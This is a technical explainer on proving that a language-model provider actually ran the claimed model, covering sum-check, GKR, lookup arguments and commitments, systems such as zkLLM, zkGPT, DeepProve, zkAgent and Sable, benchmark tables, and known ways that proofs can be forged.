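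The limits have to be measured again for each new configuration, because a new GPU or software library may round differently enough to put an honest provider outside them. Yao and colleagues suggest allowing only approved configurations in the meantime. Users also need to check the published limits, because an owner who is also the provider could set them too loosely. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the same kinds of GPU can repeat the measurements.

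A dishonest client could also exploit the limits by searching for a prompt on which honest GPUs differ unusually widely, then challenging the provider's result to collect part of the deposit. The attack tests covered only dishonest providers, and the honest runs used ordinary inputs from standard datasets, so neither rules this out.

A challenger can't re-run a model without its weights. This limits TAO to open-weight models and to arrangements where the owner gives selected checkers access, perhaps under a contract or regulation. Error limits can also work with secret weights, but under different assumptions. Jin and colleagues re-run parts of the model inside trusted hardware on the provider's side, so the client never sees the weights but has to trust the hardware. Song puts the error limits inside a zero-knowledge proof, which needs neither the committee nor trusted hardware. To reduce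 the work of proving, it checks only a random sample of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass.

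## Succinct proofs of language models, from zkLLM to zkAgent

Verde and TAO need a second party that can re-run the model. With a succinct proof, the client instead checks a few numbers that depend on the entire computation. Succinct proofs suit transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, because transformers spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it.

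### Turning a matrix into a formula

Succinct proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, which is usually the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results outside this range wrap around. If p = 97, then 166 becomes 69, because 166 − 97 = 69, and −5 becomes 92. Division also gives whole numbers, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Nothing needs rounding, so all honest machines get the same answer. The prime p has to be large enough that the model's own numbers never wrap around. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), an early proof system designed for language models, uses a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements.

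The provider also treats each matrix as a formula. Number the rows and columns of a 2 × 2 matrix C as 0 and 1, and let c₀₁ be the entry in row 0, column 1. The formula is

C(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)c₀₀ + (1 − u)v c₀₁ + u(1 − v)c₁₀ + uv c₁₁

If u and v are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms vanish and the formula gives one entry of the matrix. But it also has a value at points such as u = 3, v = 5, where the matrix has no entry. Mathematicians call it the matrix's multilinear extension, because it contains no squares or higher powers of any variable. For a larger matrix, the formula has one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 24 variables.

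The extra points are useful because changing one entry of the matrix changes the formula's value at almost every point. The formulas for two different 2 × 2 matrices agree on at most a fraction 2/p of all points, so a client who compares them at one random point will almost certainly notice a difference, wherever in the matrix it is.

### Sum-check on a small example

Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and returns C:

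```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Once the provider has fixed C, the client picks two random challenges, u = 3 and v = 5, and evaluates the formula for C:

C(3, 5) = 8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97

If C is the right product, A and B must give the same value. Each entry of C is a sum of products of entries from A and B, and the formulas obey the same rule:

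C(3, 5) = A(3, 0) × B(0, 5) + A(3, 1) × B(1, 5)

Sum-check lets the client test this equation without working out the terms on the right:

1. The provider puts a variable X in place of the 0 or 1 that the two terms share. This gives A(3, X) = 7 + X and B(X, 5) = 10 + 2X. The provider multiplies them and sends the client the result, g(X) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X².
2. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed value. It does, since 70 + 96 = 166, or 69.
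3. The client picks another random challenge, say 10, and computes g(10) = 510, or 25.
4. The client obtains A(3, 10) = 17 and B(10, 5) = 30, multiplies them, and gets 510 again. It accepts the product.

Now suppose the provider changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The client multiplies that entry by 15, so C(3, 5) rises from 69 to 84. If the provider sends the true g, the check in step 2 fails, because g(0) + g(1) is still 69. The provider therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 29 + 24X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 are 29 and 55. These add up to 84, so the false polynomial passes step 2. But at X = 10 it gives 469, which is 81 modulo 97, while A(3, 10) × B(10, 5) is still 25, so the client rejects the product.

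A cleverer provider would choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at some points. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so this works for at most two of the 97 possible challenges. The first pair of challenges can also fail to expose the false product, which happens in this example if u or v is 0. A false product therefore passes with a probability of at most 4/97, or about 4%. In zkLLM's field, the corresponding bound is less than one in 10⁷⁵.

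For larger matrices, the client and provider repeat steps 1 to 3 once for each binary digit needed to number the positions along the dimension that A and B share. Two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices take 12 rounds, and the provider sends three numbers in each. Computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The provider's work on the proof grows only with the number of entries in A and B, about 34 million, so proving this step can take less work than computing the product.

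### Chaining the layers

In step 4 the client needed A(3, 10). In a neural network, A is often the output of an earlier layer, which the client has never seen. The provider therefore claims that A(3, 10) = 17, and the two sides run sum-check again on the operation that produced A. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced this method, called GKR after their initials, in 2008.

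GKR starts from the model's output and works backwards to its input, both of which the client has. If the provider lied about the output, each sum-check either exposes the lie or leaves the provider with another false claim about the preceding layer, apart from a tiny chance that a challenge hides the lie. The chain ends at values the client can check. Each matrix product also leaves a claim about the weights, such as B(10, 5) = 30, which the provider proves using a commitment to the weights.

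### Rounding, softmax and GELU

Sum-check handles addition and multiplication, but a transformer also divides, takes square roots and exponentials, and rounds. Rounding is especially common in quantized models because multiplying two scaled integers gives a much larger one, which the provider has to scale down and round.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, developed cheaper ways to prove these operations. Instead of proving each step of a division, the provider supplies the answer and proves that it is right. To show that z is x/y rounded to the nearest whole number, it proves

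y(2z − 1) ≤ 2x < y(2z + 1)

For 17/5 and z = 3, this becomes 25 ≤ 34 < 35. Square roots work similarly. The provider proves each inequality by showing that certain differences are in a table of allowed values, such as the numbers from 0 to 65,535.

The proof that a list of secret values belongs to a public table is called a lookup argument. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the provider used the values 2, 3 and 2. It counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 0, 0, 2 and 1. The equation

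1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 2) = 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3)

then holds for every X at which the fractions are defined. If one of the values had been 5, the left side would contain 1/(X + 5), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal for every X. The client tests the equation at a random X, using sum-check for the long sums. To prove y = f(x) for a more complicated function, the table lists every valid pair of x and y, and a random multiplier combines each pair into a single number.

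Softmax is harder because it acts on a whole row of numbers, and a table of all possible rows would be impossibly large. In the attention layers, it turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Sun and colleagues have the provider subtract the same number from every score in a row so that the exponentials add up to about 1. This removes the division without changing the softmax.

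The provider then splits each score into digits, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For example, e^−0.347 = e^−0.3 × e^−0.04 × e^−0.007, so three tables with ten entries each can replace one table with a thousand. zkLLM uses five tables of 65,536 entries, where a single table would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

The client checks only that the resulting weights add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding, and doesn't check the subtracted number. This gives the provider some freedom over the exact values. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 1%, similar to the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic. They didn't test whether a dishonest provider could use that freedom to change a token. That possibility is also the main worry about TAO's error limits.

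GELU, a smooth function that GPT-2 applies between matrix products, has only one input, so a table of input and output pairs is enough. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for GELU and softmax, and reports that they change the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Sun and colleagues instead approximate GELU with a function they can compute from the softmax tables. Qu and colleagues replace the curved part of GELU with a polynomial and use lookups only for a comparison and the final rounding.

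### Tying the proof to the weights

The chain of sum-checks leaves claims about the weights, such as B(10, 5) = 30. A polynomial commitment fixes the matrix in advance, as a Merkle root does, but also lets the provider prove the value of the matrix's formula at any point. A Merkle tree would not help, because B(10, 5) depends on every entry of B and the client would have to open them all.

zkLLM and zkGPT both use a polynomial commitment called Hyrax. The provider arranges D weights in a square with √D rows and compresses each row into a point on an elliptic curve. These points add up in the same way as the rows, so the point for the sum of two rows is the sum of their points. The client can therefore combine the points using the multipliers that its challenge determines, which gives it a commitment to a single combined row. The provider then needs only a short proof about that row. For a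 model with 13 billion weights, Sun and colleagues' commitment took 986 seconds to compute and is 11 megabytes long. The provider computes it once and uses it for every proof.

Hyrax needs no secret setup, but a large quantum computer could break it. DeepProve, a later system, uses a variant of the KZG scheme, whose public parameters come from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so users have to trust that its creator destroyed it. Commitments built from hash functions avoid both problems but make proofs longer. When Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with and without hash-based commitments, the hash-based proof was about seven times as long, at 6.6 megabytes, though the client checked it in less than half the time. The two versions also used different fields, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

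### Replacing the client's challenges with a hash

So far, the client has picked a new random challenge after each message, so it has to stay online while the provider builds the proof. The proof also convinces only that client, because outsiders can't tell whether the client and provider agreed on the challenges beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir transform makes the proof non-interactive by having the provider compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has committed to or sent so far. In the example, a hash of A, B and C (or commitments to them) would determine u and v, and a hash that also covers g would determine the last challenge. The provider can't tailor g to that challenge, because changing g changes the hash. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof.

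The provider can still make many attempts in private, so the field has to be large. In a field with only 97 elements, a false proof would probably pass after a few dozen tries.

Sum-check also leaks information about the weights, because the coefficients of g depend on A and B. To get zero knowledge, the provider masks its polynomials with random ones. According to Sun and colleagues, this adds very little work.

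### Four systems

Sun and colleagues used these methods in 2024 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Qu and colleagues introduced a faster design for ordinary processors in 2025 and tested it on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extend the proofs from single passes to whole replies.

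| System | Model and text | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, one pass over 2,048 tokens | One NVIDIA A100 GPU, 40 GB | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million weights), one pass over 32 tokens | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | 101 kB | 0.35 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (270 million weights), whole replies | Server processors | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 12.7 to 18.1 MB (Gemma 3) | 1 to 3.7 s |
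| zkAgent | GPT-2, transcript of 512 tokens | Server processor | 0.30 to 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s |

The DeepProve proof sizes come from tests by Xia and colleagues. The two zkAgent speeds come from different versions of its paper, the faster one from the later version.

Proving became much faster between 2024 and 2025. On Qu and colleagues' server, zkGPT proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds, while ZKML, a 2024 system that uses a different kind of proof, took 4,026 seconds, 185 times as long. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100, but Qu and colleagues estimate that the A100 has about 30 times the peak computing power of their processor.

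Two changes account for much of zkGPT's speed. The first merges neighbouring calculations so that the provider rounds once instead of twice. This removes nearly half the rounding steps in GELU and in normalization (which rescales the values in each layer), and nearly 30% of those in attention. In the second, the provider commits to all the rounded results at the start, so it can prove many layers in parallel instead of one after another. Together, they reduced the proving time from 52.3 to 21.8 seconds with the same number of threads.

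Integer arithmetic raised perplexity only slightly, from 6.520 to 6.528 for LLaMA-2-13B and from 29.3 to 29.5 for GPT-2 on one standard text collection.

Accounts differ on how much of a model zkLLM and zkGPT cover. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM as proving the entire inference process. Gailly and colleagues, who built a competing system, say that zkLLM covers only specific components such as softmax, and call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT proof does start after the model has converted the tokens into lists of numbers, so the client would have to do that conversion itself.

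### Proving a finished reply

A language model normally runs once for each new token, so the obvious way to prove a reply is to prove every run. At zkLLM's speed for a 2,048-token text, proving a 500-token reply this way would take more than four and a half days.

Most of that work would be repetition. To prove the 500th token, the provider would have to prove the model's calculations for the previous 499 again. Companies that serve models avoid this by storing earlier results in memory, but a proof would then also have to show that the provider read back the right values. Gailly and colleagues rejected both approaches as requiring too much computation.

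Instead, they prove that the finished reply is correct. This works because of the causal mask, a rule that makes the computation at each token in a transformer depend only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose the prompt is "The cat" and the reply is "sat down". During generation, the model first processes "The cat" and outputs "sat", then processes "The cat sat" and outputs "down". A single pass over "The cat sat down" produces the same scores at both points, since later words can't affect earlier ones. The provider proves this one pass, then proves that each token in the reply is the one the decoding rule selects, such as the token with the highest score.

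If the provider starts from a single token and proves 512 passes over texts of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 512 tokens, it proves the calculations for a total of 131,328 tokens. With one pass it proves them for 512, about 257 times fewer, and opens the commitment to the weights only once. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent proves a 512-token transcript 767 times as fast as zkGPT, so by this rough count the single pass accounts for most of the gain, and other improvements for a factor of about three. Verification time falls from 4,361 seconds to 0.42 because the client checks one proof instead of hundreds.

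Xia and colleagues' tests of DeepProve also show that longer replies take less time per token to prove. With a 64-token prompt, proving Gemma 3 took 352 seconds for 32 new tokens and 1,319 seconds for 512, so a reply 16 times as long took less than four times as long to prove. The longer test was a single run. In a separate test with 24 threads on their own server, they proved 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 that Gailly and colleagues had reported for the same text length on a 24-core server. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

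The single pass has to use exactly the same numbers as the original generation. This is hard to guarantee with floating-point kernels, so Gensyn's single-pass check needs special ones. With integers, fixing the scale used for rounding is enough. If the provider set the scale from the largest value in the whole text, a later token could change the rounding of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the scale from the weights alone.

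Wang and colleagues also extend the proof to agents, language models that call external tools such as search engines or programs. An agent's transcript contains the tools' results, and a dishonest provider could invent them to steer what the model does next. zkAgent therefore adds proofs that data from a website arrived over an authenticated connection to that site and that any program the agent called ran correctly. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.7 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

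The main weakness of this evidence is that the models are small. Llama-3.1-405B has about 3,300 times as many weights as GPT-2. zkLLM's result is more encouraging, because it proved a model 100 times as large as GPT-2 at about the same speed as zkAgent, taking 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. Proving whole replies from a 13-billion-parameter model at a similar speed on a GPU therefore seems feasible, though proving the choice of tokens would add some work.

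*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds separate proofs for common operations rather than one large proof. A provider can combine these proofs to suit different models.

### Where the provider's time goes

Sum-check can prove a matrix product with less work than computing it, but Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running that layer at 16 bits on the same GPU. This is partly because zkLLM, like zkGPT, uses field elements of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller multiplications. GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but the provider can't use them for these multiplications without redesigning the proof system.

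The provider also has to do more than prove matrix products. It recomputes every intermediate value in the field, commits to many of them, performs a lookup for each rounding or exponential, and opens the commitments at the end. Qu and colleagues broke down the 21.8 seconds that zkGPT takes:

- 12.1 seconds for lookups
- 5.7 seconds for the layer-by-layer sum-checks
- 3.2 seconds for combining the claims that these leave about the committed values
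- 0.8 seconds for committing to the intermediate values

They had already cut the time to prove all the matrix products in GPT-2 from 9.8 seconds to 1.5 on a single thread, mainly by having the provider skip zeros and reuse multiplications by small integers.

The breakdown of time differs in other systems. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the most time, at 36% of the total. With 2,048 tokens, this fell to 26%, and recomputing the model in the field rose to 44%. A longer text creates more intermediate values, but the number of weights stays the same. In DeepProve, committing took 18% to 25% of the time and opening only 5% to 9%. Speeding up one operation may therefore help one system much more than another.

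Memory can limit a prover before time does. To prove a 1,024-token prompt on Gemma 3, DeepProve used up to 260 gigabytes of main memory, nearly a thousand times the size of the model at one byte per weight. Xia and colleagues couldn't get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-parameter model on any machine they tried.

They also tried to speed up zkLLM with four software changes, including faster elliptic-curve arithmetic and less copying to disk. Some helped and others slowed it down, and the time per layer went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. This doesn't rule out better software, but it suggests that this design has few easy gains left. Xia and colleagues' version was also slower than the original. At 47.8 seconds per layer for 2,048 tokens, the model's 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, while Sun and colleagues reported 620 seconds (about 10 minutes) for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The two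 teams used different versions of the code and of the A100.

Using smaller numbers could make proving faster still. Some newer proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, whose elements fit in ordinary processor registers. Xia and colleagues also cite a company, Attestable, that works directly with 8-bit integer matrix products and reports proving 53 tokens a second from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100 GPU.

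### Predictable challenges

All these proofs depend on challenges that the provider can't predict. Suppose the provider in the small example knew that u and v would be 3 and 5. It could change the top row of C from 19 and 22 to 24 and 26. The client multiplies these entries by 8 and −10, so the first change adds 40 and the second subtracts 40. C(3, 5) would still be 69, so the client would accept a false product.

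A simple programming mistake can make this possible. If the code leaves C out of the hash that produces u and v, they stay at 3 and 5 whatever the provider claims C to be. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such mistakes, which it named Frozen Heart, in several proof systems. It warned in a post republished by malware.news that attackers could use them to forge proofs. Including the whole statement in the hash fixes the problem, but a programmer can easily miss a value, and tests that use only honest proofs won't reveal the omission.

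*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that works even when the code has no such mistake. It applies to a standard GKR-based proof made non-interactive with Fiat–Shamir. The attacker designs a computation that contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenge the proof will use. The computation then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but has the same value at that challenge. The client checks only that point, so it accepts the false claim. The attack works for any hash function that fits inside the computation.

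The security proofs for Fiat–Shamir assume a truly random function in place of the hash. No computation could contain such a function, so the proofs don't cover this case. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), warns that such idealized models can give people confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, he calls the vulnerable situations "highly contrived" and notes that researchers have known of related weaknesses since 1986.

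For a published language model, Schneier's view seems reasonable. The client and provider agree on the computation beforehand, and running a transformer doesn't require computing the proof's hash function. A developer could in principle design weights to do this, but that would be very different from training a useful model. The risk is greater if an untrusted party can choose the program, as might happen with an agent's tools, and the proof of that program uses GKR. Users could reduce the risk by accepting only programs reviewed by someone they trust.

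Ordinary gaps between a design and its code are probably a more immediate danger. Xia and colleagues found one in the version of zkLLM they tested. It rejected shortened weight files and corrupted intermediate values, but the proof still passed when they changed the weights' values. The code never tied the weights to the claim, so a provider could have used a different model of the same size. The design in Sun and colleagues' paper includes this step.

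Even a valid proof can mislead a client if the weights are secret. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could commit to a model with the advertised structure and number of parameters, but choose weights that make most of the network do nothing useful. It could then get the same answers from a much smaller model, and every proof would still be valid.

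## Sable, an exact proof of a 32-billion-parameter model's reply

DeepProve and zkAgent prove whole replies, but only from models with fewer than 300 million weights. Sable does the same for Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than 100 times as large, on a single GPU. Solberg designed it around an integer version of the model that specifies the result of every rounding, so a reply passes the check only if it matches that version exactly. zkLLM leaves the provider some freedom over the exact values.

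A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, the random draw used to pick each token, and the point where the reply ends. Like DeepProve and zkAgent, it proves one pass over the finished text.

### The model the provider has to run

In a transformer, each token carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. Sable's integer model stores them as 24-bit integers. Before a matrix multiplication, it divides them all by the smallest power of two that puts every result between −127 and 127, then rounds. For example, it would divide 900, −350 and 3 by 8 and get 113, −44 and 0.

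In this example, the 900 is so large that the 3 disappears. The program that converts a model to integers therefore first applies a fixed random rotation, which spreads large values over the whole list without changing what the floating-point model computes. Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes under four minutes. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so two people who run it on different hardware may occasionally get different values for a weight. A mismatch between someone's recomputed commitment and the registry's therefore doesn't prove tampering on its own.

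Random draws also use whole numbers. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 4 and 3. At the standard setting, each token's weight is 4,096 × e^(score − highest score), rounded to a whole number. The weights are 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. A hash of the seed and the token's position supplies a random fraction, say 0.7. Multiplying this by the total and rounding down gives 4,309. The first token covers the numbers from 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the model picks the second. Weights below one half round to 0, so the model never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one.

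The client supplies the random number used to derive the seed, but a provider could refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count the refusals for each prompt. A reply must end at the first stop token, or at an agreed maximum length if none appears.

To prove its replies with Sable, a provider has to serve the integer model rather than the ordinary 16-bit one. The two models often produce different tokens, so a long reply from the 16-bit model would almost certainly fail the check even if the provider was honest. Solberg wrote software to serve the integer model and compared it with SGLang running an 8-bit floating-point version of the same model. With one request at a time, the integer model generated 27.5 tokens per second and the floating-point version 25.3. With 32 requests at once, the integer model generated 429 tokens per second against the floating-point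 version's 542, and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The integer model has no defined output if certain intermediate values leave their allowed range, so an honest provider has to abort. This never happened in tests on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 unusual sequences, such as random digits or one token repeated 4,096 times. Someone who knew the weights might still find an input that causes it.

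### What the integers cost in accuracy

Solberg compared three integer models with their 16-bit originals on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Same likeliest token | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
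| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Using 8-bit numbers doesn't have to raise perplexity this much. Two 8-bit schemes already in use raised it by only 0.7% and 1.6% on Qwen2.5-32B. About a third of Sable's increase on that model comes from the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter. Storing them in 12 bits would remove that third, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and nearly 1.7 times as long for 16,384. On the two Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the increase without slowing the proof, so careful calibration may reduce it further.

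Rounding can also change how a model answers. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by reasoning step by step, while the original did so in 92. The integer model got 89.2% of its step-by-step answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct ones. Clients should therefore test the integer model on their own tasks rather than rely on the original's published scores.

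### Equations that hold only modulo a prime

zkLLM's field is so large that the model's numbers never wrap around. Sable works modulo a much smaller prime, p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433. Numbers below p fit in a single machine word, which makes the arithmetic much faster. But sums in the model can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of p, and multiplying one by a small number can take it past p.

Suppose the provider has to divide 5 by 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, and keep the whole part. It supplies an answer q and a remainder t, and proves

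5 = 16,777,216 × q + t

The right answer is q = 0 with t = 5. But if q = 127 and t = 6, the right side is 2,130,706,438, which is p + 5 and therefore equals 5 modulo p. The equation holds modulo p but is false over the integers. Both numbers also pass the obvious range checks, since q is no larger than 127 and t is smaller than the divisor. A dishonest provider could use this to turn a 0 inside the network into 127, the largest value allowed.

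Sable prevents this by limiting every term's size. For this kind of division, it allows divisors only up to 2²². Each side of the equation is then at most 2²⁹ in size, so the two sides differ by at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If they are equal modulo p, their difference is a multiple of p, and the only multiple that small is 0, so the equation also holds over the integers. Solberg derives a similar bound for every equation in the proof, and the provider uses lookups to show that its values stay within the limits.

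These bounds are easy to miss. During development, Solberg's random search found false values that passed the check for one kind of multiplication. With another bound left out, a forged proof could have changed every token that a small test model generated. Sable now rejects both forgeries.

Lookups have a similar problem. A value outside the table adds a fraction such as 1/(X + 5), which normally has nothing to cancel it. But p copies of the value add p/(X + 5), which is 0 modulo p, so the check would miss them. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

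To keep its challenges hard to guess, Sable draws them from two larger fields. Each element consists of four numbers modulo p in one field and eight in the other, so the fields have about 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ elements.

### One layer at a time

For 16,384 tokens, the intermediate values take up several terabytes, far more than the computer's memory can hold. The provider still has to commit to all of them before it learns the challenges. Sable gets around this by computing each layer more than once:

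1. The provider runs the model forwards. At each layer it computes the values, commits to them and discards them, keeping only the layer's input.
2. After the last layer, it hashes all the commitments to get the challenges for the lookups.
3. It then works backwards through the layers, as in GKR. It recomputes each layer's values from the stored input and proves that layer.
4. Once the final challenges determine which committed values the client will see, it recomputes each layer again and opens those values.

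At 4,096 tokens, recomputing a layer takes about 42 milliseconds and proving it takes about a second, so recomputing adds little time. GPU memory use peaks at 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384. A sequence of 32,768 tokens didn't fit on the 96-gigabyte GPU.

### A commitment built from hashes

Sable's polynomial commitment uses only a hash function. To prove the value of a matrix's formula at a random point, the provider uses folding, which repeatedly halves a list by combining neighbours with a random challenge. The matrix A from the sum-check example has entries 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the challenge 10, each pair a and b becomes (1 − 10)a + 10b, so 1 and 2 become 11, and 3 and 4 become 13. With the challenge 3, 11 and 13 become (1 − 3) × 11 + 3 × 13 = 17. This is A(3, 10), the value the client needed in that example.

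Random checks would rarely catch a single false entry, so the provider first encodes the list with a Reed–Solomon code. It treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as there are numbers. For example, the list 3, 5 becomes the polynomial 3 + 5X, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so any change to the list changes at least three of the four values. For longer lists, any change alters more than half of the encoded values.

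The provider puts the encoded values in a Merkle tree and folds them. Each new value depends on only two old ones, so the client can check a fold at a random place by opening those two. Sable checks 153 random places.

### Proven and conjectured bounds

A dishonest provider can put a list in the tree that matches a valid encoding in most places and hope the client never checks the others. If a fraction a of the list matches, the provider escapes t checks with probability aᵗ.

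For 4,096 tokens, Sable has about 32,600 encoded lists, too many to fold one by one, so the provider combines them using random multipliers and folds the result. This is safe only if errors in different lists don't cancel. A proximity gap guarantees that they almost never do. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that if at least one list is far from every valid encoding, the random combination is too, except with a small probability.

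The number of checks depends on how far from a valid encoding this guarantee extends. The table shows three limits for a code that doubles the list, as Sable's does:

| Limit | Share of places where a false list can match | Checks for an escape probability of about 2⁻⁷³ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the code's minimum distance | 75% | 177 | Proved |
| Johnson radius | About 71% | 153, with Sable's safety margin | Proved |
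| Capacity | Just over 50% | About 75 | False very close to the limit, partly open below it |

Solberg uses the Johnson radius. A soundness error of 2⁻⁷³ is too high when a provider can make many attempts in private, so Sable also requires a proof of work. Before the provider learns which places it must open, it has to find a number whose hash meets a condition that only one in 2³⁰ hashes satisfies, which takes about a billion tries per attempt. Solberg includes this work in the soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³. About 30 of the 103 bits therefore come from the extra work, and the chance that any one completed attempt succeeds is still about 2⁻⁷³.

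The security argument is least firm where Sable combines lists of different lengths and folds twice between commitments. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers exactly this procedure, so pieces the argument together from existing ones. A small loss of security here probably wouldn't matter, because the chance of errors cancelling is only about 2⁻¹⁶³.

Designers of other hash-based systems often set their parameters by assuming that proximity gaps extend almost to capacity, as zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains. Under this conjecture, each check would provide nearly twice as much security, so a proof could open about half as many places. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved the versions behind several widely used systems, including FRI and WHIR. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck's *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*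 (2026) gave a simple counterexample, and Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (2026) worked it out in detail. This counterexample applies only very close to capacity, within a distance that shrinks as the lists get longer.

Weaker versions of the conjecture may still hold, and some have been proved. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) proves that the gaps exist at any fixed distance short of capacity if the field's size is prime and the lists are long enough. The result doesn't give bounds tight enough for choosing a real system's parameters. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) gives usable numbers, but only slightly past the Johnson radius. Chiesa and colleagues report that other researchers have ruled out a general bound of this kind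 beyond that radius for some binary fields.

This leaves many existing systems with less proven security than their designers intended. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on proximity gaps, and they reach their full 128-bit target only if the conjectures hold. The foundation has set up a prize for settling the remaining questions, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys. Sable's security doesn't depend on the answers, but it needs about twice as many checks as it would have under the original conjecture.

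### Time, price and size

Solberg tested Sable on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. Each sequence was a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 generated ones. The overhead in the table is the proving time divided by the time Solberg's own software took to run the integer model on the same GPU.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Overhead | Proof size | Verification, one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
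| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50× | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41× | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53× | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17× | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving a 4,096-token request on Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, and proving a 16,384-token request costs 28 cents. Putting four 4,096-token sequences in one proof lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per sequence. For one 4,096-token request, the overhead is a factor of about 90 compared with running the 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang.

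These tests involved almost no text generation, which takes much longer per token than reading a prompt. A request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply takes about 20 seconds to run if the GPU handles nothing else. At the measured rate, the proof would take about 104 seconds, or five times as long. But providers normally serve many requests together. Solberg's software finished 32 such requests in 77 seconds, or 2.4 seconds each, which brings the overhead back up to about 43 times the running time.

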